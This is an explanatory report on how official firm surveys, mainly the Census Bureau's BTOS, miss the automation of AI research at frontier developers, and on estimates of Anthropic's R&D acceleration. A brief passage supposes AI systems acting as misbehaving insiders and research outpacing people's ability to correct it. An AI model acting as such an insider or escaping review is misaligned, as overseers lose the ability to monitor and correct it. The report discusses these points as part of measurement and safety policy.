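# What official statistics can and cannot reveal about frontier AI automation

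## Official statistics and the automation of AI research

Official statistics on artificial intelligence (AI) come mostly from surveys in which government agencies ask samples of businesses whether they use it. The best-known American figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts the share of firms using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026, and at 19.8 percent at the end of that period. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and potential dangers of AI models, published a different kind of estimate, based on about eleven weeks its researchers spent with internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice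 as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the researchers' best guess at the main cause was the use of AI to build better AI.

The Census Bureau's figure reveals nothing about METR's, because the Bureau's survey is designed to count firms that use AI, and each firm answers yes or no. A company that trains the world's strongest AI models counts the same as a dental practice that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot. The economist Nathan Goldschlag, who reviews the main federal surveys in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, puts the sample at about 1.2 million businesses. Five companies would make up about 0.0004 percent of that sample. All five would presumably have answered yes years ago, so nothing that happens inside them now can raise the rate. If research at Anthropic sped up tenfold next year,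 the national rate would not change. The rate could also double because shops and law offices started using chatbots, even if the pace of AI research stayed the same.

Narrower categories are of limited help. The Bureau's rate for the information sector, which includes software publishers, was 39.7 percent in early May 2026. That sector also includes newspapers, film studios and telephone companies, and the rate is still only the share of respondents who answered yes.

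### Statistical agencies and firm surveys

A statistical agency is a government body whose main work is to collect and analyse data to describe groups of people, households or firms. American law defines a statistical purpose as describing or estimating the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. The three American agencies that matter most for AI are the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called on all three to study AI, but it sought evidence about jobs.

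A number counts as an official statistic because of who produced it and under what rules, not because it is accurate. The United Nations Statistical Commission set out the usual rules in 1994. Agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds, explain those methods in public, keep individual answers confidential and use them only for statistics. METR's estimate is not an official statistic, and neither is a figure that a company publishes about its own engineers. The confidentiality rule causes little trouble when a percentage is based on a million firms, but a great deal when it is based on five, because the figure could reveal what individual firms answered.

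In most firm surveys, the statistical agency draws a sample from its business register, a list of all the firms in the country. It usually includes the largest firms every time and a random selection of the rest. It sends each sampled firm a questionnaire, which someone there, perhaps the owner or a person in the accounts office, fills in or ignores. The agency then scales up the answers it receives, so that if it sampled one small firm in fifty, each reply stands for fifty firms. It publishes totals and percentages, leaving out any based on so few firms that a reader could work out an individual reply. The Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the source of the 19.8 percent, this way every two weeks. The survey asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. Since November 2025 the question has covered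 use "in any business function".

The Annual Business Survey, a longer Census Bureau questionnaire, has room for more detail, but it has included AI questions only in some years. Goldschlag notes that its results on AI use in 2020–2022 came out in autumn 2024. A two-year delay is a nuisance for most economic questions, but it is a bigger problem for tracking AI, because the pace of progress in Anthropic's models changed in less time than that.

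### Frontier developers and what they automate

A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Every list of them includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many also include Meta, Amazon and xAI. METR has run pilot risk assessments with all of these companies except xAI.

The number of frontier developers can range from three to about a dozen, depending on who is counting and why. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted written policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, applies the term "frontier developer" to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that more companies will cross as computing gets cheaper. A statistical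 agency would have to choose a definition before it could survey these developers.

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into stages in which researchers come up with ideas, decide which to pursue, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results. AI can do some or all of the work at any stage. A researcher might only ask a model for hypotheses, or teams of AI systems might carry out the whole sequence while people mostly check that the experiments ran correctly.

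A July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gathered some examples from inside the companies. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI* that companies used AI most heavily in engineering, above all for writing code. One machine learning researcher told the workshop that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in thirty minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Companies also use language models at very large scale to grade other models' outputs, a job that once needed human judgement. Staff often start using a new model before its public release, so a frontier developer's internal tools can be better than anything its customers have.

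The two groups define automation differently, which matters for measurement. Chan and colleagues count any use of AI to carry out part of the research. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI "that accelerates progress", so statisticians would have to measure the effect of that use before they could tell whether automation had happened. Chan and colleagues' definition is easier for statisticians to use because they can measure the effect separately from the use of AI. It also includes research on AI safety and security. Toner and colleagues include only work that makes AI systems more capable, but this covers designing and manufacturing better hardware for that purpose.

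### Use, share of work and speed-up

Much of the confusion about AI statistics comes from failing to distinguish whether an organisation uses AI at all, how much of its work AI does, and how much AI speeds up that work.

The simplest measure is the adoption rate, the share of firms that use AI. It is informative while a technology is spreading, and the Census Bureau's figures show AI spreading among firms with at least 20 employees. It cannot track further change among frontier developers, because they all use AI already.

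Any figure for AI's share of the work depends on which work is counted. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all of their coding to AI. Chan and colleagues cite both statements, which cover coding but not choosing which experiment to run or noticing that a surprising result is a bug. AI could write 90 percent of a company's code and do almost none of the thinking about research directions, and a single percentage for its share of the work would hide that difference.

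The speed-up is how many times faster research or AI progress goes than it would without AI help. With a speed-up of two, a year's work achieves what would otherwise have taken two years. The speed-up is by far the hardest of the three to measure, because it compares the real company with a hypothetical one that has the same people and computers but no AI help, and nobody can observe the hypothetical one.

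The increase in research output cannot be inferred from the share of work that AI does either. In July, METR (2026) pointed out that if Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before, this would not amount to eight times as much research. If coding had taken up half of their time, one standard economic formula implies that each researcher would get about 2.8 times as much done. The result depends on the formula and on the assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

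Even an accurate figure for each researcher's output would not show the pace of AI progress, because experiments also need computing power. A team with twice as many ideas but the same computers may only have more experiments waiting to run. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which some readers could have taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company revised the text to make clear that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities.

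METR's "twice as fast" compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. This is not quite a speed-up in this sense, because a company can also accelerate for reasons unconnected with AI, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. Estimating the speed-up also requires deciding how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR thinks AI caused most of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that counting this extra computing power separately brings AI's share below half. Both accept that Anthropic has accelerated and disagree only about the speed-up.

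### Who wants the speed-up

AI companies have the most immediate use for measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, because some have written such acceleration into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can reach the threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The second is for AI capabilities to advance as far in one year as they would in two "at baseline", which includes both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial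 part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

The judgement matters because Anthropic's plans for the period after the threshold include recording critical development activity and watching for bad behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. But the evidence arrives late, since the research behind faster progress is finished by the time test scores show it. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. On 10 November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The question had already been close a few months earlier. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),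 thought it plausible that models from mid-July had met the threshold.

Lawmakers have a different need. GovAI notes that company policies of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But when Toner and colleagues looked at the early transparency laws, they found that none concentrated on indicators of AI research automation, and that the public depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Chan and colleagues list decisions that would go better with real numbers, such as what companies should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. They worry that people may lose the ability to follow and correct research that runs faster than they can review it. Among their recommendations is that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly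 published as totals for the whole industry, which is close to a description of what a statistical agency does. Others would use blunter means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI in a repeating loop.)

Forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up AI research because faster research produces better AI sooner, which may speed up research again. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, cites economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress into months. Small differences in the present speed-up can therefore lead to very different forecasts, and experts have been far from agreeing on its size. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt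 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

Better data might not settle whether automating AI research would lead to runaway progress or a plateau. At the Georgetown workshop, people who expected one outcome could explain away evidence for the other. Some see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of a feedback loop, while others see a sign that the easy tasks are being automated first. The participants still wanted the indicators collected, and agreed that the extreme outcomes were possible enough to prepare for. Toner and colleagues raise the possibility that progress could accelerate enormously inside the companies with few outward signs until the resulting systems are used in the wider world. Until then, the share of American firms using AI could stay at about one in five.

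## Which firms are sampled, which answer, and how answers are weighted

A frontier developer can drop out of the data at several steps between the business register and the 19.8 percent that the Census Bureau reported for early May 2026, or it can stay in and have almost no effect on that figure.

### From the register to the sample

The Census Bureau builds its business register from tax returns and its own surveys. BTOS covers businesses on the register that have paid employees and receipts of at least $1,000, excluding farms, railways, religious organisations, government bodies and a few other groups. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B* (2024), the country has about 5.8 million employer businesses.

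The list from which firms are sampled is always slightly out of date. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the sample for July 2025 to July 2026 came from the 2023 register. Staff used newer records to remove firms that had closed, but a firm that opened in 2024 could not enter the survey until the next sample. That delay hardly matters for a dental practice, but it is long for AI companies, which can become important within a few years. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, for example, and many lists of frontier developers already include it.

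Each year the Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from the list, roughly one in five. Before drawing, it divides the list into strata and samples each one separately. In BTOS a stratum is usually one industry sector in one state, such as construction in Ohio, and the Bureau takes the same percentage from every stratum. Within each stratum, staff order the businesses by metropolitan area and annual payroll and then pick at regular intervals, so that the sample includes businesses with large and small payrolls roughly in proportion to their numbers.

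The Bureau then splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 businesses and invites one panel every two weeks, so each business is invited every twelve weeks, four or five times in total. After a year the Bureau replaces the whole sample, and a business that has taken part stays out for at least another year. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork but prevents the Bureau from following any one company for long. If Anthropic had been in the 2025–26 sample, it could not have been in the next one.

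Most business surveys always include the largest firms, which statisticians call certainty units. Because these firms are certain to be selected, each one's answer represents only itself. *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (National Academies, 2018) reported that all of the Bureau's annual economic surveys had certainty units. According to the Census Bureau's *Annual Business Survey Methodology*, the 2024 round of that survey automatically included every firm with more than 500 employees and every firm selected that year for the government's main survey of business research. It also included some firms with fewer than ten employees if they spent enough on research. Any frontier AI developer would almost certainly qualify for automatic inclusion.

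BTOS has no certainty units, which are firms that a survey always samples. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), most of them Census Bureau economists, point out in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that large businesses are no more likely to be selected than small ones. This design suits a survey that estimates percentages of firms. A survey of total retail sales has to include Walmart because leaving it out would distort the total, but in a percentage of firms Walmart counts as only one of 5.8 million.

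A frontier developer has the same one-in-five chance of selection as a bakery. If there are five developers, a yearly sample would contain one of them on average, and nearly a third of samples would contain none.

### Which firms answer

Answering BTOS is voluntary. In 2024 the Bureau expected at least 30 percent of invited businesses to reply, based on the survey's first year. Bonney and colleagues found that about 16 percent replied between September 2023 and February 2024. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent, or about 117,000 businesses, from November 2025 to February 2026, when the survey included a supplement on AI. The Bureau also missed three rounds during the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025 and did not collect them later.

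In any two-week period, a firm has about a 3.4 percent chance of being in the panel surveyed. The response rate is 10 percent, so if developers respond at the same rate as other firms, the chance that at least one of five developers is among the respondents is about one in 60.

Unlike BTOS, the Annual Business Survey is compulsory, and the Bureau sends further letters and emails to firms that do not reply. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a survey much like BTOS, the Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which is voluntary, but its sample always includes every business with 250 or more employees. *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) gives its latest rates.

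| Survey and period | Must firms answer? | Businesses asked | Response rate | Largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS (US), November 2025 to February 2026 | No | about 1.2 million | about 10% | Same chance as any other firm |
| Annual Business Survey (US), 2024 | Yes | about 330,000 | 63.3% | Always in, above 500 employees |
| Business Insights and Conditions Survey (UK), June 2026 | No | 38,656 | 26.0% | Always in, from 250 employees |

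A legal duty to answer clearly helps, but more than a third of the American firms surveyed still did not respond in 2024. Response was slightly higher in the survey's first round. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) reports that 69 percent of more than 850,000 firms replied. The Bureau planned to study nonresponse bias in that round if response fell below 80 percent. By 2024 the threshold was 60 percent, so that year's response rate of 63.3 percent did not require a study.

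Some surveys also narrow the group of firms they set out to describe. The European Union's yearly survey of technology use in firms leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. In the United States a rule like that would remove most firms, since about 57 percent have fewer than five employees, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. An adoption rate from such a survey describes a different population, even if both surveys ask the same question. (They do not, and economists at the St. Louis Fed, in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, think the wording could account for much of the difference between European and American rates.)

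### What silence does to the figure

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when firms that answer differ from firms that do not. Let r be the response rate. The true adoption rate is r times the rate among responders plus (1 − r) times the rate among nonresponders. A survey that simply reports the responders' rate is therefore off by:

bias = (1 − r) × (mean of responders − mean of nonresponders)

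Suppose a quarter of the invited firms answer, and 18 percent of those firms use AI, compared with 24 percent of the firms that don't answer. The survey estimate is then 18 percent, but the true rate is 22.5 percent. The bias is 0.75 × (18 − 24), or −4.5 percentage points.

The error in this example depends more on the gap in AI use between firms that respond and firms that don't than on the response rate. If response fell from 25 to 10 percent, the error would grow from 4.5 points to 5.4. If response rose to 63.3 percent, the rate for the Annual Business Survey, the error would still be 2.2 points. But if the nonresponding firms used AI at a rate of 19 percent instead of 24, the error would be less than one point, even at 25 percent response. This is why statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warn that response rates are a poor guide to nonresponse bias.

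Nobody knows how much AI use differs between firms that responded and firms that didn't, because the survey has no answers from the second group. If a tenth of the invited firms respond and 18 percent of those use AI, then without further assumptions the true rate among all invited firms could be anywhere from 1.8 percent, if none of the other firms use AI, to 91.8 percent, if they all do.

There are some reasons to think that firms that answer BTOS differ only modestly in AI use from those that don't. Most of its 24 questions concern topics such as sales, staffing and prices, so enthusiasm for AI probably has little effect on who replies. Bonney and colleagues also found that the patterns in the 2023–24 answers, with more AI use in large firms and in the information sector, broadly matched those in the compulsory Annual Business Survey for 2016–2018. This is better evidence for the patterns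 than for the overall level of AI use, because the two surveys covered different years and AI changed a great deal in between.

The Bureau's published margins of error do not account for this problem because they cover only sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of firms. Allen counts about 20,000 replies per round at the end of 2025. If those were a simple random sample of all firms, the usual 90 percent margin around a figure of 18 percent would be less than half a percentage point either way. The hypothetical bias above is about ten times as large, and the margin would not include it.

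### How the answers are weighted

Agencies try to correct for nonresponse by giving some answers more weight than others. Suppose an agency surveys 800 small firms and 200 larger ones. Eighty small firms reply, and 15 percent of them use AI. Sixty larger firms reply, and 35 percent of them do. Unweighted, that is 33 users out of 140 replies, or about 24 percent, which is too high because larger firms use AI more and replied at a higher rate. So the agency counts each small firm's reply as ten firms and each larger firm's reply as three and a third, which lowers the estimate to 19 percent.

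That figure is right only if the 720 small firms that didn't reply use AI at the same rate as the 80 that did, and the same goes for the larger firms. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", meaning that within each group, whether a firm answers is unrelated to what it would have said. If 20 percent of the silent small firms used AI, the true figure for all 1,000 firms would be 22.6 percent, but no one could tell that from the replies.

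BTOS uses two adjustments of this kind, one after the other. The first groups firms by state and size, and the second by sector and size. A single grid of state, sector and size would be more precise, but many of its cells would hold fewer than ten respondents, so one odd reply could distort a cell's results. The two simpler grids miss some combinations of state and sector. If software companies in California were less likely to respond than both software companies elsewhere and other Californian firms, the weights would not fully correct for it.

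There are also only three size groups: up to four employees, five to nineteen, and twenty or more. An architecture office with 25 staff is therefore in the same group as Alphabet, and its answers may be used to represent Alphabet when Alphabet does not reply.

The published AI adoption rate may be slightly too high because very large firms seem to be overrepresented in the responses. Allen notes that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but 2.2 percent of BTOS responses. Since the Census Bureau samples every stratum at the same rate, the most likely explanation is that large firms answer more often, although the two counts may also define a firm differently. The weights treat all firms with twenty or more employees alike, so they cannot correct for an excess of very large ones. Large firms also use AI more. The Bureau put their adoption rate at 37 percent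 in spring 2026, nearly twice the national figure.

The Annual Business Survey's tables on business characteristics, which cover subjects like technology, include no adjustment for nonresponse. The Census Bureau says the percentages in these tables describe the firms that responded and are not estimates for all firms.

### Why the developers vanish

The ordinary, firm-weighted rate counts every firm once, so if five developers among 5.8 million firms all switched from no to yes, it would rise by about 0.0001 of a percentage point. The Bureau publishes the rate to one decimal place, and about 5,800 firms would have to switch to move the last digit by one.

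If a frontier AI developer happened to be sampled and replied, BTOS would overcount it. About 20,000 replies represent 5.8 million firms, so the average reply stands for about 290. At that weight, Anthropic would count as roughly 290 firms if it replied and as none if it didn't, and either way the effect on the national figure would be too small to see.

One improvement is to weight each firm by its number of employees, which gives an employment-weighted rate that is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI. This makes a big difference to the national rate because firms with at least 250 employees have 56.2 percent of all employees. For November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a firm-weighted rate of 18 percent and an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent from the same replies.

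Employment weighting explains only part of the gap between the BTOS and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty. Allen compares the BTOS figure of 18 percent with the 78 percent that the Atlanta survey found in November 2025, and thinks that the surveys' different samples, together with heavier AI use at large firms, probably explain a considerable share of the difference. The Atlanta survey goes to senior executives, includes many more large firms and weights by employment. But the employment-weighted BTOS figure, which came out after Allen's note, is 32 percent, so weighting closes only 14 of the 60 points. The rest must come mainly from what the surveys ask, whom they ask and which firms reply.

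Weighting by employment does even less to make the developers visible, because those that are independent companies are small employers. Even on the generous assumption that five developers had 10,000 employees each, they would together have 50,000 of roughly 130 million private-sector employees, or about 0.04 percent. That is some 400 times their share of the firm-weighted rate, but still far too little to notice. BTOS also tells firms to leave out contractors when they count employees, which reduces the developers' weight further if they rely on outside staff for tasks like grading model outputs.

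Employment weighting also gives a firm less weight in the statistic the more of its staff it replaces with AI. A developer that handed half of its research to AI systems and cut its staff by half would count for half as much as before.

An AI developer that belongs to a very large company gets a lot of weight, but mostly from employees who do other work. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which also sells advertising, runs data centres and operates driverless taxis. If Alphabet says it uses AI, all of its employees count as working for a firm that uses AI, regardless of what happens at DeepMind. Amazon's weight likewise comes mostly from its warehouses and delivery network.

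### Industry codes and conglomerates

Sector figures might reduce this problem, since a developer is a much larger part of a smaller group, but the first difficulty is finding the right sector. The standard American industry codes have no category for companies that train AI models. A developer could plausibly be classified under software publishing, which is in the information sector, or under scientific research, which is in professional, scientific and technical services. As Allen notes, professional services also includes lawyers, accountants, consultants and advertising agencies.

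Companies that do several kinds of business are harder still to classify, and each survey has its own rule for them. BTOS counts a firm with sites in more than one sector only in the national figure, not in any sector total. It does the same with states, so a developer with offices in San Francisco and New York is missing from the totals for California and New York. The Annual Business Survey counts a firm with several sites in every industry where it operates, so one answer from Amazon could raise the AI rates for retail, warehousing and information. The British survey assigns a business to the activity that employs most of its people. Under that rule, Amazon's AI research would probably be counted under logistics or retail.

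Of these, the BTOS rule is perhaps the most damaging for anyone interested in AI, because it excludes the large technology conglomerates from the information sector's rate. The sector's 39.7 percent rate in May 2026 covers only information firms that do not also operate in another sector.

The Bureau considered surveying the separate parts of large companies. In interviews, companies told its researchers that they would be unwilling to supply an email address for every site, and that doing so would be a burden, an extreme one for very large businesses. Bonney and colleagues explain that BTOS therefore surveys at the company level. This has a partial exception, because the Bureau selects businesses by employer identification number, a tax number, and a company can have several. According to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*,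 such a company may receive several invitations and should answer each one for the business named on it. Whether an AI laboratory inside a conglomerate could receive its own form would then depend on how the parent company organises its payroll.

In most cases one person gives one answer for the whole company. The 2025–26 supplement asked separately about 15 business functions, including research and development, which is more useful for studying the automation of AI research. But a single yes from Alphabet would have to cover its research on driverless cars and computer chips as well as language models.

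### When the whole population is five

An agency that wanted to know about frontier developers could survey all of them instead of drawing a sample. With only five developers, this would cost almost nothing and eliminate sampling error. The usual margin of error would then be zero, but that would be misleading, because nonresponse would be a much bigger problem than in a survey of millions.

If one of the five developers refuses, the response rate is 80 percent, which is high for an ordinary survey, but a fifth of the population is missing. Suppose the survey asks how much AI speeds up research, the four companies that answer report an average of 1.5 times, and the true figure at the fifth is 3 times. The survey average would be 1.5, or 50 percent faster, when the correct average is 1.8, or 80 percent faster. The bias formula gives the same error, 0.2 × (1.5 − 3), or −0.3.

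If one of five frontier developers does not answer, reweighting can only count each of the other four answers as one and a quarter companies, which assumes that the missing developer resembles the average of its rivals. In a survey of millions of firms, such an assumption can be roughly right, because the many bakeries that replied can represent the many that didn't. No similar firm can stand in for a missing frontier developer. A developer's decision to refuse may also depend on what its answer would have been. A company that has just had a breakthrough in automating its research has more to hide from competitors, and a company with disappointing results may not want investors to hear about them.

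Agencies also fill in missing answers from other records. When a firm does not answer the Annual Business Survey's questions about its owners, the Census Bureau takes the answers from the firm's earlier replies or from population censuses and surveys. Failing that, it uses the answers of a similar firm. In the 2024 round, these substitutes made up about 31 percent of the estimated receipts. The method works well enough for the sex or ethnicity of a firm's owners, which rarely changes. It would work poorly for the speed-up at a frontier developer, because last year's figure would be a poor guide to this year's and there is no similar firm to draw on.

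A law could make answering compulsory, and an official could telephone each of the five companies, so all five would probably reply. The quality of the replies would depend on who wrote them. BTOS sends its invitations mostly to email addresses that companies gave in earlier Census Bureau surveys. When the Bureau tested its AI questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know their company's technical plans. They tended to choose "do not know", as the Bureau had hoped. At the end of 2025, about 10 to 11 percent of respondents gave that answer to the AI question. The Bureau includes them in the total when it calculates percentages. Leaving them out would raise a rate of 18 percent to about 20.

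Researchers disagree about how much this distorts the results. Goldschlag reports disagreement over whether the agencies' forms go to junior staff who are badly placed to answer, and Allen doubts that respondents' ignorance is the main reason BTOS finds less AI use than other surveys. But in the 2025–26 supplement, only 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance reported using AI in any business function. It seems unlikely that the rest used none. In many of them, someone probably used AI and the person filling in the form did not know.

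Other surveys choose respondents differently. The British office does not specify who should complete its form, and warns that more specific information may be less reliable as a result. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), from the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), contacts the most senior person responsible for decisions about data at each head office. Choosing a senior respondent can also bias the results. Allen points out that executives may feel pressure to report using AI as a sign of efficiency, and that they expect larger productivity gains from it than workers do.

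Any employee of a frontier developer could say whether the company uses AI, but would struggle with harder questions, such as how much AI speeds up its research. An accountant could not answer that, and the head of research could only give an opinion. The average respondent completes BTOS in about nine minutes, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic alone took about eleven weeks.

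## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Even a respondent who knows exactly how a company uses AI has to answer the question as worded. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed a few words of its AI question, and the national adoption rate rose by about seven percentage points from one published round to the next. It had risen by about four points in the year before the change.

### The original BTOS question

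From September 2023 the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during a specified two-week period. They could answer yes, no or do not know.

The two-week period matters because many firms use AI only occasionally. A landscaping company that uses an AI tool to design a garden every few months would have to answer no in most rounds. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites an Italian consumer survey that suggests how large this effect can be. In April 2024, 36.7 percent of respondents had used AI in the past twelve months, but only 20.1 percent in the past month.

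The Bureau defined AI only by example, listing machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, followed by "etc." An office manager who uses ChatGPT every day might not recognise it in that list. Bick and colleagues named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney in their survey of workers, because some people know the products better than the concept. The Bureau's definition also sets no minimum for what counts as AI, so almost any firm with an email account could truthfully have answered yes, since spam filters use machine learning.

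A question about the whole business may cover only its domestic operations. Respondents to a draft form in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) must include all domestic locations, subsidiaries and divisions, so Alphabet would leave out Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

The phrase "producing goods or services" caused the most trouble. Allen explains that the Bureau deliberately chose cautious wording to pick up significant uses of AI and leave out trivial ones. Bick and colleagues instead read the Bureau's later explanation as implying that it had always meant to capture more than production, although the tests the Bureau cites suggest that respondents understood the phrase narrowly. Many firms seem to have taken the words literally, whatever the Bureau intended.

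### What respondents thought the question meant

Agencies test questions with cognitive interviews, in which a person fills in a draft form while an interviewer asks what each question means to them and how they arrived at their answer. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request*, staff planned up to 30 interviews for January to March 2025, in two rounds of 15. They recruited from firms in the Annual Business Survey and prioritized those that had reported using AI.

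The interviews mainly tested the new supplement on AI, and staff planned only light questioning about the regular items. The script still had interviewers ask respondents what "Artificial Intelligence" meant to them, what time period they had in mind and whether they would need to consult a colleague. It also placed a long list of business functions, from finance to legal work, straight after the regular AI question, so someone who had just answered no could then tick "human resources" on the list.

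Ramp, an American company that sells software for managing business spending, publishes a rival index of AI adoption. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation of its new wording. Some respondents had thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others first answered no, then described using AI for hiring, project management, accounting or research and development, or using software with AI built in.

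The Bureau probably drew these findings from the early 2025 interviews. If so, the findings show that people misread the question but not how many did, since the Bureau spoke to at most 30 firms and sought out AI users. They also show that a firm could use AI in its research and, in good faith, report that it did not, which matters for AI research automation.

During the same tests, the Bureau tried two smaller changes but adopted neither. One asked about "providing services" instead of producing them, and the other asked about a calendar month instead of two weeks. The question it introduced in November 2025 kept the two-week period and replaced the production phrase with "in any of its business functions".

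### The size of the jump

Goldschlag puts the adoption rate at 10 percent in September 2025, under the old wording, and 17.3 percent in November, under the new one.

Some of that increase is real growth, because the autumn shutdown left roughly two months between the last round with the old question and the first with the new one. Allen found that the rate under the old question had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, real growth accounts for less than one point of the jump and the new wording for more than six.

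That is only an estimate, because no published round has answers to both questions. The St. Louis Fed economists describe the change as a natural experiment, which is partly fair. In a true experiment, though, the Bureau would have sent the old question to a random half of one panel and the new question to the other half, then measured the effect of the wording as the difference between the halves.

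The effect also varied by industry. Among the five large industries Allen examined, the rate rose proportionally least in professional services, by 10.6 points, or 47 percent, which implies an increase from about 23 to 33 percent. It rose proportionally most in manufacturing, by 7.5 points, or 159 percent, which implies an increase from about 5 to 12 percent. A plausible reason is that a law firm uses AI on the legal work it sells, while a factory may use AI in its sales office long before it uses any on the production line.

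A jump like this is a series break, meaning that it comes from a change in method rather than a change in the world. The Bureau started a new series in November 2025, so a continuous record back to 2023 requires joining the two. The national ratio of 17.3 to 10, or 1.73, can convert the old national figures, but it does not fit every industry. Multiplying by it would put manufacturing at about 8 percent under the new wording, when the actual figure was 12, and professional services at 39 percent, when it was 33. Industries have changed at different speeds, so even the national ratio would probably have been different in 2023.

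The break also damaged the Bureau's forecasts. Goldschlag shows that firms' answers about the next six months had predicted the old series well. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, and the share using it began to climb faster about six months later. But in the summer of 2025 firms were predicting their use of AI in production, and by the time those six months were over the Bureau was asking a different question.

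### Why Europe seemed to be ahead

For a while, American and European statistics conflicted on which economy used more AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 workers in the United States and six European countries in early 2026. They found that 43 percent of the Americans used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) at work, compared with 32 percent of the Europeans. The European rates ranged from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in Britain. Yet in official surveys of firms for early 2025, 7 percent of American firms used AI and 20 percent of firms in the European Union did.

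The European figure comes from a yearly survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates and national agencies carry out. Firms see a list of technologies and tick the ones they use:

- analysing written language, as in text mining
- speech recognition
- generating written or spoken language or programming code
- recognising objects or people in images
- machine learning for analysing data
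- automating workflows or helping with decisions
- machines that move by themselves, such as autonomous robots, vehicles and drones
- generating pictures, video or sound

A firm that ticks at least one AI technology counts as an AI user, whatever it uses the technology for. The agencies then ask those firms what they use it for: marketing or sales, production or service processes, administration and management, logistics, computer security, accounting and finance, and research and development or innovation.

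Production is one of the less common uses of AI among firms in the EU. Bick and colleagues, the St. Louis Fed economists, report that about 21 percent of AI-using firms there use it for production, compared with about 35 percent for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organising business processes and 23 percent for accounting. The old American question would have missed most of this use.

The apparent European lead came from comparing a broad question with a narrow one. When measured the same way, only about 4 percent of EU firms used AI for production in early 2025, compared with 7 percent of American firms, so the United States was ahead among firms as well as workers.

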